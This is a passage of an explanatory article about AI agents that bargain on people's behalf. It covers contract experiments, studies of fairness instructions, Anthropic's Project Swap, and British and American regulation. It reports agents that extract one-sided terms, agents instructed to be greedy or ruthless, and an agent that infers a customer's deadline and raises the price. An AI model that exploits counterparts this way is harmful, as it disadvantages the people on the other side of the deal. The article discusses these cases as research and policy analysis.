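In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract about which tiles they would pay for. One version turned the agreement into a structured record that a program enforced. Another used the conversation as the contract, and a separate model checked on every turn whether it covered a move. The table shows how often both players reached their destinations on boards where each needed the other's chips.

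| Contract | Both players arrived |
|---|---|
| None | 61 per cent |
| Enforced by a program | 79 per cent |
| In plain language | 46 per cent |

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, but the players needed four, so they still had to trade. With a plain-language contract, they proposed half as many further arrangements, and when they refused one, they usually explained that they already had a contract. They seem to have relied too much on an incomplete contract.

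On boards where only one player needed help, the program-enforced contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. However, a binding contract also enforces unfair terms. In other games, the players negotiated over a share of each other's points for arriving, and 39 per cent of those contracts on the unequal boards gave points to only one side. The stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points from contracts in which it made a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

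The players in CT-Bench had no hidden preferences to infer, so its results concern broken promises rather than exploitation through theory of mind. Most models also played each board only once under each condition. Still, an enforceable contract would make selective disclosure safer in one respect. The shop owner could tell the supplier that delivery matters most to her if he had to keep the delivery date he promised in return.

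### Giving the agent fair aims

All these protections assume a counterpart that will take as much as it can. A principal could instead instruct its own agent to be fair. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, studied how such instructions combine with theory of mind. Two agents had up to five rounds to agree how to divide $10, and got nothing if they failed. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also had each agent either act without reasoning first, reason step by step, or reason about its own beliefs and goals, the other agent's, or both. Six models played 2,700 games in total.

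Two fair agents always reached a deal, almost always in the first round, and split the money evenly. Greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 opening offers and received 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that theory of mind brings agents closer to human norms, but this doesn't mean it makes them fairer, because they set a separate norm for each aim an agent is given. The norm for a greedy proposer is to ask for at least 70 per cent, so asking for 70 counts as closer to the norm than asking for 60.

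Theory-of-mind reasoning also had little effect on proposers. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, thinking about the other agent reduced their deviation from the norm by 0.16, but not reasoning at all reduced it by 0.14. Agents that decided whether to accept an offer gained more from theory of mind. However, when the researchers accounted for dependence between the simulations, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, while most effects of the assigned aim remained. The study therefore gives little reason to think that inference alone promotes fairness. An agent that infers what its counterpart will accept can use this to make a fair offer or a greedy one, depending on its aim.

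An agent can treat the other side fairly without getting a much worse result for its principal. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to care about everyone's result. But the instruction to care about everyone's result protects the other side, not the person who gives it, and the other side usually can't see it.

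### Rules for agents that bargain for people

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case and still respect a reasonable outcome. Anthropic, which declined to comment, had considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. It was also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Alon and colleagues' receiver faced the same choice when it set its checks.

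Anthropic's researchers had already compared AI negotiating agents with human ones in their report on Project Swap. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Both the signed mandate and the certificate mainly protect the principal. A duty to get the best price could harm the counterpart, because an agent that has worked out the counterpart's limit would have to use it.

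Regulators have since concentrated on existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four British regulators, set out how current rules apply to personal AI agents in a joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that launch such agents. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes the DRCF's complaint that not all firms had approached the regulators early or openly.

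Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four regulators, responded that consumer protection law applies to such products. The CMA (2026) said businesses must treat people fairly, give clear information that doesn't mislead, and use fair terms. Shortly before the Financial Times report, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in an opinion piece, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, that companies in the United States are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do.

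These rules could help a customer whom a shop's agent has misled. They offer much less to the bicycle shop's owner when she negotiates with her supplier, because both are businesses, or to two colleagues whose agents haggle over a used bicycle. And a seller's agent that correctly infers a customer's deadline and raises the price may not have misled anyone.

A business can also protect itself by refusing to bargain with agents. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) asked Zach Shefska about this possibility. Shefska heads CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He accepts that dealers may check whether an agent has its principal's authority, but argues that a dealer who gives written prices to human shoppers should need a compelling reason to withhold them from an agent. Dealers do have some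 reason to be wary, since weaker seller agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit in a study described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Refusing all agents avoids that risk, but it also turns away customers who would rather use one.

One of the researchers, Jiaxin Pei, thinks it would help if firms were more open about their use of AI. Shefska expects agents to identify themselves, and mentions a protocol from Meta and the software company Sierra that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. People would then know when they are dealing with a machine that may be analysing everything they say. But identification can also put the agent's principal at a disadvantage, because a counterpart that learns which model it is facing can look up how that model tends to bargain and whether it gives in to people who keep asking.
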